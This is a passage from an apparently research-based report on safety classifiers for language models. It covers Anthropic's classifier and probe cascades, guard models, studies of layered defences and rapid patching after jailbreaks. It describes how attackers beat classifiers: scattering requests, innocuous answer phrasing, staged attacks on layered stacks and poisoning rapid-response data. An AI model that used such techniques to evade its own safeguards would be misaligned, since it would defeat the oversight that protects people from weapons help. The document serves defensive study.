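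Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. The team based this estimate on 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's prices for each model. The average input, which includes earlier messages and any documents, was 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607. The input classifier reads the input and the output classifier reads the answer. Because both classifiers are the same size, about 97% of the extra cost comes from having a second model read the input, so any large saving has to come from that step.

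### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues attacked the older design again and found two weaknesses, both of which came from using separate classifiers for the request and the answer. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking input, where the input classifier missed it. They could also have Claude phrase its answer in innocent terms, which worked because the output classifier checked the answer without seeing the question.

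The disguises made Claude less accurate. The team tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA question set. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 49% with one of them and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who used either disguise to get help with difficult chemistry would lose much of that help. But because accuracy differed so much between the two, the team suspected that someone could find a disguise that reduces it even less.

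Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. A question about "food flavourings" and an answer that uses them in place of laboratory chemicals look much stranger together than apart. The team didn't have to train a new classifier, because their input classifier already worked well when it kept reading into the answer. The computer stores its calculations for the conversation so far, so it doesn't repeat them for each batch of tokens.

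Per attempt, human red teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier as in the older pair of classifiers. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because the older pair used a smaller model to read answers.

### Why a cheap first stage saves money

Most conversations are obviously harmless, and it is wasteful to have a large classifier read all of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller classifier in front. It screens everything, and only the conversations it finds suspicious go on to the larger one. If $c_1$ is the cost of running the small classifier on a conversation, $c_2$ is the cost of the large one, and $f$ is the share of conversations that go on, the average cost is

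$$c_1 + f c_2$$

In one system, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a large classifier. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total because it screens everything.

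The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging conversations because a false alarm only uses some extra computing. The user notices nothing unless the large classifier also flags the conversation. Out of 1,000 ordinary conversations, the small classifier might send 100 to the large one, which might then block one.

This arrangement, called a cascade, saves money but is somewhat less secure. The system blocks something only if both classifiers flag it, so an attacker needs to fool only one. If the small classifier misses 2% of attacks and the large one misses 5%, the cascade misses between 5% and 7%. The developer can reduce the small classifier's misses by lowering its threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own collection. Human red teamers found about as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the cascade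 as in the single exchange classifier.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than that exchange classifier, but part of the saving came from a newer model and improved software, which by themselves made the large classifier three times cheaper. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the simple sum predicts.

### Reading the model's own calculations

The small classifier still had to read every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that Claude computes anyway at each of its layers while it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

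$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations after token $t$, $W$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Computing $p_t$ for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

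A probe this simple is easily distracted, so the team changed its training in two ways. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one alarming word couldn't condemn a whole answer. They also weighted the tokens unequally. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless introduction, and one of them then turns to weapons. The labels apply to whole answers, so ordinary training would tell the probe that the introduction is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on 50%. To avoid this, the team gave each position the weight

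$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The training concentrates on the passages that the probe finds most alarming and almost ignores the introduction. It also punishes the probe heavily for being sure that a harmless passage is harmful, which is the mistake that would cut off an innocent user's answer.

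The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than either alone, and much better than combining the two classifiers with each other. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the large classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe seems to pick up signals that the large classifier misses, which makes it useful as a second layer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. That is plausible, but the fixed collection of attacks is weak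 evidence for it, because the red teamers seem to have written them before the probe existed. Human red teamers tested the finished system harder, spending about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the large classifier. The final score for those is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, so a high probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score.

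The formula for a cascade's average compute explains most of the reduction. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average falls roughly eightfold, from 0.43 units to about 0.055. This agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report over the earlier cascade.

### What the headline figures compare

The paper's best-known result, a 40-fold cut in computing cost, compares the finished system with the single exchange classifier, the most expensive design the team tried. Against a rebuilt version of the original pair of classifiers, the cut is about 29-fold. The paper gives these figures for the four systems:

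| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the finished system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The original system's 23.7% was a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

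The paper also mentions a 100-fold saving from using the probe-first design instead of running the new large classifier on every exchange. That experiment used a test set of exchanges about weapons, while the earlier figures for the finished system came from ordinary traffic.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the finished system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct relative to the 0.38 percentage points measured in early 2025. But that earlier figure came from 19 conversations on a different model, with a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. The rebuilt original refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop from that is about a third. The two designs in between refused slightly less than the finished system. These differences are small, and the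 team measured them on different models at different times, so the safest conclusion is that all four systems refuse very little traffic and the last one needs much less compute.

The 0.05% counts everything the system flagged, including any harmful requests, so the share of harmless requests refused can't be higher. It is also an average over all users, and the classifier will flag someone who works with toxins far more often than someone who asks for recipes.

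### Open guard models

Companies that don't build their own classifiers can download a guard model, a general-purpose classifier that another organisation has trained and published. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of such safeguards, tested Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, with one of Meta's small open models. About 23% of attempts succeeded, averaged over nine kinds of attack. The result was almost the same whether Llama Guard checked the request or the answer.

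The 23% average is misleading because the attacks differed so much. When Llama Guard checked requests, the least effective attack succeeded 2% of the time and the most effective one 91%. Without the most effective attack, the average would have been about 14%. An attacker can choose which attack to use, so 91% is a better estimate of their chance of success than the average.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on prompts from public test collections and on new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy. It classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only about six points lower on the new prompts. In another test, the Qwen model's accuracy changed by only one point when the researchers reworded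 its instructions in seven ways, so stability under rewording evidently doesn't guarantee stability on new prompts.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, also found that classifier-based defences gave limited protection and caused extra refusals of harmless requests. They were comparing these defences with their own training method, so they had some stake in the result.

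Llama Guard's 23% and Anthropic's 4.4% are not directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks, models and definitions of success. Llama Guard also has to recognise many kinds of harm, while Anthropic trained its classifiers on one narrow subject. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as a classifier from written instructions. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less. This supports the idea that specialised training helps, but the results don't show how much of Anthropic's advantage over Llama Guard would remain if both were given the same test.

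### What a fixed set of attacks can't show

Sharma and colleagues tried to avoid the problem that Qwen3Guard ran into. They set aside 5,681 jailbreak prompts that used disguises absent from the classifiers' training, and the classifiers still blocked more than 95% of held-out attempts. So the classifiers hadn't merely memorised the disguises they trained on. But the test could include only attacks that its builders knew about or could think of, so the score measures how well the classifiers cope with unfamiliar examples of known kinds of trick. It gives little evidence about how they would cope with a trick that nobody had invented yet.

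The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the others, which shows how hard it is to make a test set truly unfamiliar. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier did better partly because the held-out disguises, though new to the input classifier, led Claude to write answers much like those in the output classifier's training data. Some of the disguises also made Claude's answers so garbled that they looked suspicious.

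Fixed tests are still useful for comparing designs, because every version faces the same attacks and the developer can run them in an afternoon. Cunningham and colleagues used them to choose how many layers the probe should read and how to train it. They also warn that a team relying only on such tests can end up tuning its classifiers to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming as well. Human testers can find problems that a test of the classifier alone would miss, such as bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found that these bugs could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound.

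The classifiers' own history provides the best evidence that attackers adapt. The original design blocked over 95% of the automated attacks, and testers then found the two weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an attack on the exchange classifier that Anthropic had deployed for biology. The researchers tested 25 harmful prompts on each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The attack got 92–100% of the prompts (at least 23 of 25) past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. The next best attack got 84% past it on two of the models, but those models lost 10–14% of their ability.

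The result undermines the hope that any disguise good enough to fool a classifier would also make the model too confused to be useful. However, the evasion rate covers the classifier alone. It doesn't account for bans that might have interrupted the attacker during development, or for a patch that might have followed the attack.

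## Experiments on whether several safeguards fail together

Anthropic's comparison covered only its own probe and classifiers. Other developers often combine safeguards on the assumption that mechanisms that look different miss different attacks. Published tests of this assumption were still rare in August 2026, when Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote that nobody had checked it for any pair of jailbreak safeguards, overlooking Anthropic's comparison.

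### Seven safeguards and three classes of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023 that refuses harmful requests only weakly. A likelihood filter blocks messages whose wording has a very low probability under a language model, and a simpler statistic flags unusual text without using a model. A guard model with 8 billion weights checks the request and the answer. Two probes check Vicuna's activations for signs of harm, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer.

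The last two safeguards change how Vicuna answers instead of blocking messages. One is a standing instruction that reminds it to refuse harmful requests. The other, an aggregator, alters a few characters in each of several copies of the message, has Vicuna answer each copy, and goes with the majority.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, and tried each in three forms. They sent the plain request, the request with one fixed, unnatural string of characters added, and a fluent prompt that an automated search had tuned for that request. The five safeguards that can block a message stopped these shares:

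| Safeguard | Plain requests | Fixed string added | Fluent tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Text statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

### Why a block rate depends on the attack

The likelihood filter stopped every prompt that contained the added string and none of the others. Fluent English is probable wording, so it never crosses the filter's threshold, regardless of the request. The filter would look perfect in a test that used only the added string and useless in one that used only fluent prompts, so its block rate is meaningful only if the attack is specified.

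The probes' block rates also depend on the model. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 2, a Meta model that refuses far more readily. The filter, the statistic and the guard model gave the same results as before because they use only the text. The middle-layer probe, which uses the model's activations, now stopped 49% of the fluent prompts.

The guard model stood out against the automated search, cutting its success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. But it hardly reduced the success of a second attack, in which a language model wrote the prompts. That attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, with about a thirtieth as many tries as the search, and 22% of the time on unprotected Vicuna. The comparison probably makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked without it.

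A safeguard can also have a high block rate but add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 tuned prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway. The text statistic blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

### Three ways to measure joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 requests got through. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. As a control, they ran the same search three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, and the correlation between those runs averaged 0.62. Two safeguards agreed about as closely as two attacks on an unprotected model, so these correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share a serious weakness.

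Much of the agreement between safeguards comes from the requests, because some are easy to get Vicuna to answer and others are hard. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. An earlier version of the study also used the same random starting points for different safeguards, so two searches could follow the same steps and make unrelated safeguards look alike.

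The researchers next gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, the situation that the formula for correlated layers describes. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, the highest possible value, because neither blocked any prompts. This correlation gives no evidence about whether the two share a blind spot. The researchers could tell this only because they had also run the prompts on unprotected Vicuna.

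Finally, they attacked the assembled system. The six safeguards other than the guard model together let 57% of attempts succeed, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone. With all seven safeguards, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, and with the guard model alone, 9 did. That difference is too small to show that the other six added anything.

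Based on the separate tests, the six safeguards together should have let through only 47% of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but part of it is probably luck. Their prediction counts a request only if six separate searches all succeeded, and any search sometimes fails by chance. For example, the likelihood filter and the text statistic blocked none of the fluent prompts, so using both should change almost nothing. Together they let through 72%, about the same as unprotected Vicuna, but the prediction from the separate tests was 65%.

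The full stack also refused far too many harmless prompts. Of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, Vicuna alone refused 8 and the full stack refused 83. When each safeguard was tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of the prompts, so the stack refused 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. On another set of 400 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, the stack refused 398. These sets are much harder than ordinary traffic, but a product that behaved like this would be useless for anything near a sensitive subject.

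### Two judges compared with a judge and a list of rules

Apart from the guard model, most of these safeguards did little against the tuned prompts, so the study provides little evidence about pairs in which both layers work. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such pairs in a related setting, where safeguards check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

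Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. The list of rules missed 13.4%. For the list and one of those judges, independent mistakes would have let 1.4% past both, and 1.3% got past.

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

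Here $P$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, $n$ is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge together, $n$ is about 2.1. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, not referrals to a human, $n$ was between 1.2 and 1.4 for pairs of judges and between 1.9 and 2.1 for a judge paired with the rules. Judges from different companies overlapped in their misses nearly as much as judges from the same company.

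This suggests that a crude layer of a different kind can add more than another sophisticated layer of the same kind. But independence isn't enough, since the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of examples they weren't written for. Improving one layer may not improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the dangerous actions that had got past both the old rules and three judges together.

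Nobody was trying to get past these safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches. Yang's statistical tests detected no overlap between the mistakes of the rules and those of the judges, but that doesn't establish that the mistakes are independent, since any overlap may have been too small to detect.

### Which combinations helped in CASCADE

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations more widely, with 15 defences and 19 known jailbreak attacks. They placed the defences at three stages. Input guards block a request, input modifications reword it or add a reminder to behave safely, and output guards check the answer together with the request. They picked five attacks to represent the rest and measured how much, on average, each combination reduced those attacks' success against Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An attack had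 between 5 and 80 tries at each request and counted as successful if any one of them worked.

Combining input guards gave the clearest benefit. Meta's tiny Prompt Guard 2 cut attack success by 54% on its own, and WildGuard, a much larger guard model, cut it by 80%. Together they cut it by 87%, and adding a third guard raised this to 94%. A guard that has no effect alone can still be worth adding. Against one of the attacks, Prompt Guard 2 alone made no difference, but adding it to WildGuard lowered the share of requests that got through on Vicuna from 60% to 43%. Prompt Guard 2 presumably blocked some of the 80 tries at each request, which matters little when many other tries succeed but more when WildGuard has already blocked most of them.

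The failures of output guards overlapped more. Llama Guard 3 left 33% of the original attack success, and WildGuard, used on answers, left 29%. If they failed independently, the pair would leave just under 10%, but it left 16%. This estimate is rough because the figures are averages over attacks that differ a lot. Adding two more output guards reduced the remainder only to 12%. Even with all four, one attack succeeded on about half of the requests. Adding two input guards to two output guards cut that attack's success from about 55% to between 16% and 20%, which is a good reason to guard both inputs and outputs.

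Input modifications reduced attack success much less. Two of them reduced it by about 2%. A safety reminder reduced it by 18%, but when Luo and Han added the reminder to a pair of output guards, the average reduction stayed at 83.7%.

They recommend three combinations, depending on whether the developer cares most about memory, answer quality or security. They also tested these on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

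| Combination | Average cut in attack success, older models | Best attack's success, GPT-5.4-mini | Best attack's success, Gemini | Harmless prompts blocked | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 86.7% | 21.5% | 57% | 1.2% | none |
| Two input and two output guards | 94.6% | 1% | 13% | 7–8% | 0.5 s |
| Two input guards, reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | 0% | 16.5% | about 8% | 2.2 s |

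The harmless prompts are 250 XSTest questions designed to sound risky, and the unprotected models refused none of them. The two input guards blocked only three, but let one attack succeed on more than half of the harmful requests to Gemini. Four guards stopped far more attacks, but blocked six or seven times as many harmless prompts. Using five guards and a reminder instead of four guards added nearly two seconds of delay and did not lower the best attack's success rate on Gemini.

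Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, so none had been adapted to get past a stack of guards. The averages in the table therefore overstate how well the guards would hold up against adapted attacks.

### How much a blocked user should learn

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested a layered system on a set of clearly dangerous requests. The system stopped every ordinary attack, but it failed on 71% of the requests when the researchers used an attack designed for layered systems. That figure assumes that the attacker can tell which layer blocked each failed attempt, as users of Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 could at the time.

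In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the same team advises developers to make refusals from all layers look alike, with the same format and response time. A user whose harmless question gets blocked needs to know that it was blocked, and perhaps how to appeal, but not which component blocked it. The advice is easy to follow, though it conflicts with some conveniences. For example, offering blocked users a less capable model may reveal that a classifier stopped them rather than the model's own refusal.

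Hiding this information isn't enough by itself. An attack developed on a different system, without access to the target, still succeeded 33% of the time. The team therefore also advises companies not to use publicly available models as filters, since anyone can download one and practise attacks on it.

### From small open models to commercial systems

Researchers can measure joint failure only when safeguards fail fairly often, which makes weak systems much easier to study than strong ones. So few attacks succeeded on Llama 2 that Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't get a stable control for their first measure. Luo and Han tried the leading commercial models in pilot runs, found that attacks almost never worked, and chose weaker models instead. These failed attacks are weak evidence that the commercial models are robust, because the attacks were already published and companies have had time to block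 them.

Some differences between the laboratory stacks and commercial ones make the laboratory stacks easier to jailbreak, and others make them harder. McKenzie and colleagues used smaller models than companies probably do and lacked Anthropic's large sets of artificial training examples, so their filters were probably weaker. But they also let the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for any commercial service. None of the three teams that tested jailbreaks banned the attacker or fixed a vulnerability during an attack. The two 2026 studies tested only single messages, not long conversations.

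The percentages therefore don't apply to Claude or ChatGPT, but the warnings about measurement do, because they don't depend on model size. OpenAI's argument for training its refusals and classifiers separately is reasonable, but only a test of both on the same attacks can confirm it. Anthropic came close to such a test when it ran its input and output classifiers on the same red-teaming prompts. The results suggest that the two classifiers catch partly different attempts, but nobody wrote those prompts to beat the finished pair.

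## Experiments on patching after a few observed jailbreaks

In the experiments so far, the safeguards stayed the same while researchers attacked them, but a developer can change its safeguards after seeing a jailbreak work. Two terms of the cost formula depend on these patches: $k$, the number of times the developer patches the jailbreak, and $S$, the cost of finding a substitute. If the attacker can get around a patch by changing a few words, $S$ is close to zero and the patch hardly helps. A useful patch therefore has to block versions of the jailbreak that the developer hasn't seen yet.

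Alwin Peng and colleagues named this approach in their November 2024 paper *Rapid Response*. The developer watches for successful jailbreaks, has a language model write many variants of each one, and uses both the examples and the variants to update its safeguards. The paper assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example by reviewing logs, but not while the model is writing it.

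### A benchmark that simulates new jailbreaks

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies, each representing a determined attacker's new approach. The defender sees a few successful examples of each strategy, in some runs only one, and updates its safeguards. The researchers then attack again, first with the same strategies and then with versions altered to simulate an attacker trying to get round the patch. The training examples and both sets of test attacks make different harmful requests, so a defence can't do well by memorising topics. The researchers also use harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to measure the effect on ordinary users.

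The researchers tested attacks on three chatbots, GPT-4o and two small open models, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 checking each request. They averaged the results across the three. To produce variants, a larger Meta model read an example, summarised its strategy and applied it to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, and some no longer resembled the original.

The paper compares five ways to use the examples and variants:

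| Method | What the system does with the examples and variants |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes a search pattern for each one, and the system blocks any message that matches a pattern. |
| Fine-tuned input classifier | Llama Guard 2 trains further on them and on an equal number of harmless messages. |
| Classifier on embeddings | A simple classifier learns to separate them from harmless messages, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). |
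| Retrieved examples | The system finds the five that are most similar to an incoming message and shows them to Llama Guard 2 before it decides. |
| Defensive suffix | A model writes a short safety reminder for each one, and the system adds a suitable reminder to the end of similar messages. |

### What one example was enough to block

The fine-tuned classifier did best. After training on one example of each strategy and its variants, it cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold (99.6%) and of altered versions more than 15-fold (93.6%).

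The average success rate over both kinds of attack was then about 1.3%. These figures imply that roughly 2.5% of the altered attacks still worked, down from 35–40%, and under 0.5% of the unaltered ones did. This estimate is rough because the reductions are averages over three chatbots. An attacker who kept altering an old trick would succeed about once in 40 attempts instead of once in three. That is a large rise in $S$, but a patient attacker could still make 40 attempts unless the developer also banned her accounts.

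Text patterns also cut the success of the same kinds of attack more than 15-fold after one example. They did much worse against altered versions, as expected of a method that looks for particular wording. The classifier on embeddings had the same weakness. Retrieved examples did better against altered attacks, and the defensive suffix sometimes worked better on them than on the originals.

### More variants, or better ones

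The fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks when trained without the variants, compared with 1.3% when trained with all of them. In the run without variants, the researchers repeated the one observed example until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less than generating more of them. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest cut the fine-tuned classifier's remaining failures by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next. The other four methods gained little from a more capable model. Generating more variants roughly halved the failures of text patterns and embeddings but barely helped the defensive suffix.

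This is good news for developers, since they can generate as many variants as they like but have to wait for real examples.

### The effect on harmless requests

All five methods made the system refuse more of the harmless WildChat messages, and the fine-tuned classifier added the fewest refusals. The researchers had set its threshold so that, on the training data, the system refused as often as before.

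This was an easy test because the classifier had trained on other WildChat messages, and automatic filters had already removed inappropriate content from the collection. Peng and colleagues also suspect that Llama Guard 2 had not been trained on WildChat before, so part of its improvement may come from adapting to that kind of message. The result gives little evidence about how the classifier would handle a biologist whose everyday questions look like dangerous ones.

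Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on its protections against help with CBRN weapons, includes a harder test. After one round of patching, the classifier blocked 21.5% of the harmless biology questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, up from 17.9%. If every patch added 3.6 percentage points, five patches would bring the figure to about 36%. Anthropic thinks it can limit the problem by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. Its patch for Fable 5 had a similar side effect.

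### How quickly a company can patch

For the same report, Anthropic tried rapid response on about 16,000 prompts written by human red teamers. It sorted them by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. The red teamers, rather than the researchers, decided how the later attacks would differ from the earlier ones. But they were attacking an older classifier, so none of them was trying to get around the patch.

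Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and testing it took one to two hours. Deploying it sometimes takes days, and the company says it can often complete such a response within one to ten days. If an attack exposes a basic flaw in the design, fixing the flaw may take weeks or months.

These times determine how often a public jailbreak is available. Suppose the developer takes $d$ days to notice each new jailbreak and $r$ days to patch it, and that a new one appears every $g$ days. If their working lives don't overlap, the share of days on which some jailbreak works is

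$$x = \frac{d + r}{g}$$

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If the company notices and patches each one within a day, it can meet this expectation even when a new one appears every five to ten days. If noticing and patching take ten days, a new one can appear only every 50 to 100 days.

The novice in the earlier example needs 100 answers and can use three a day, so she needs about 33 days with a working jailbreak. If one works on one day in five to ten, her project takes between 170 and 330 days, even if she gets each new jailbreak as soon as it appears. She could shorten this by asking more questions on the days she has access. The one-in-five-to-ten figure was a forecast made before the system had much of a track record in use.

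### Noticing a new jailbreak in live traffic

A developer needs an example of a jailbreak before patching it. Some examples come from bounty reports and log reviews, and several teams have tried to find new jailbreaks automatically.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained it every week, using its own verdicts on the latest messages as labels. With the threshold set to flag one harmless message in 1,000, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as retraining with human labels.

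This works only while jailbreaks change slowly. If the detector labels a wholly new trick harmless, it then trains on its own mistake. The data may also understate how fast jailbreaks change, because the team drew 3,000 of them from just 76 prompts on one website and estimated their dates from users' votes. The team also assumed that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

To catch unfamiliar jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that detects them by their effect on the chatbot rather than their wording. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, a model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question. The system then tries the jailbreak with ten other forbidden questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the harmful answers cover at least five kinds, it reports a universal jailbreak. The system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did,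 but it caught some unfamiliar kinds that the detector had missed.

It also wrongly flagged up to 1% of harmless messages. On a service with a million conversations a day, that could mean 10,000 false reports, so the team suggests using the system to alert human analysts rather than to retrain a classifier automatically.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) look for unfamiliar wording instead. They found that Llama Guard caught 72% of harmful prompts in plain English but only 12% of the same prompts when they were disguised in a way it hadn't been trained on. Their own small guard model measures how far each message is from its training data and updates itself on the outliers. It identified unfamiliar jailbreaks with about 96% accuracy and typically needed only two update steps to reach its best performance against a new one.

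However, a message can be new without looking unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from live traffic. It flagged none of the messages for two of the threats, both kinds of misinformation in ordinary language, and only 20–60% of the messages for the other four.

### Six rounds of patching at Sangfor

Ming and several co-authors worked on the guard model that Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, sells to businesses such as banks. Their system also looks for unfamiliar messages, but it compares meaning rather than style, and it raises an alert only when at least 30 similar ones form a cluster. Staff then decide whether the cluster is a real threat, and they also add new jailbreaks from customers, research papers and security forums.

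Once staff have confirmed a threat, the rest of the process is mostly automated. Staff spend about two hours on confirmation and preparation, language models take five hours to write about 4,000 training samples, checks take three hours, and training takes six, for a total of about 16 hours. Two of the six updates that the paper follows needed an extra training stage and took 24 hours. The same job used to take staff 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, or about seven a month, compared with three or four before.

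This is the company's own account, and it measures time from when staff confirm the threat, so it excludes the time before the threat was noticed and the review before release. Three of the six threats that the paper follows were forbidden topics that the guard model had never covered, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks.

The results show that patching doesn't have to increase false positives. Half of the new samples are harmless, and many of those closely resemble the harmful ones, so the model can't learn to block a whole topic or style. For one type of jailbreak, the original guard model caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of harmless messages in the same style. After training on the new samples, it caught about 98% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless messages.

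Sangfor also retrains the model from scratch on all its accumulated data in every round. It releases an update automatically only if the model's F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any older threat. F1 falls both when the model misses harmful messages and when it blocks harmless ones. Over the six rounds, the model's scores rose on five general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on a sixth.

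The one failure was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that write the samples are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor. Any method that depends on generated variants has this limit, because a developer can't produce good variants of an attack its own models can't imitate. Sangfor's system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation.

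Two other projects try not to depend on live traffic. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a guard model on new attacks generated by a second system. The guard model caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine tests, but that average leaves out harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the extra training made the guard block more of them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for newly published collections of jailbreaks every week or month, picks the popular ones and adds them to its reference material without human help. Anyone can publish such a collection, and its popularity is easy to fake.

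### Corrupted examples

A safeguard that learns from attacks lets attackers influence its training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage this can do. They set up a rapid-response system like Peng's, using the newer guard model Llama Guard 4, and planted specially prepared jailbreaks among the examples. The system accepted them because they were real jailbreaks, but they corrupted the variants written from them. About 18 planted examples among 900 were enough to corrupt 1% of the training data.

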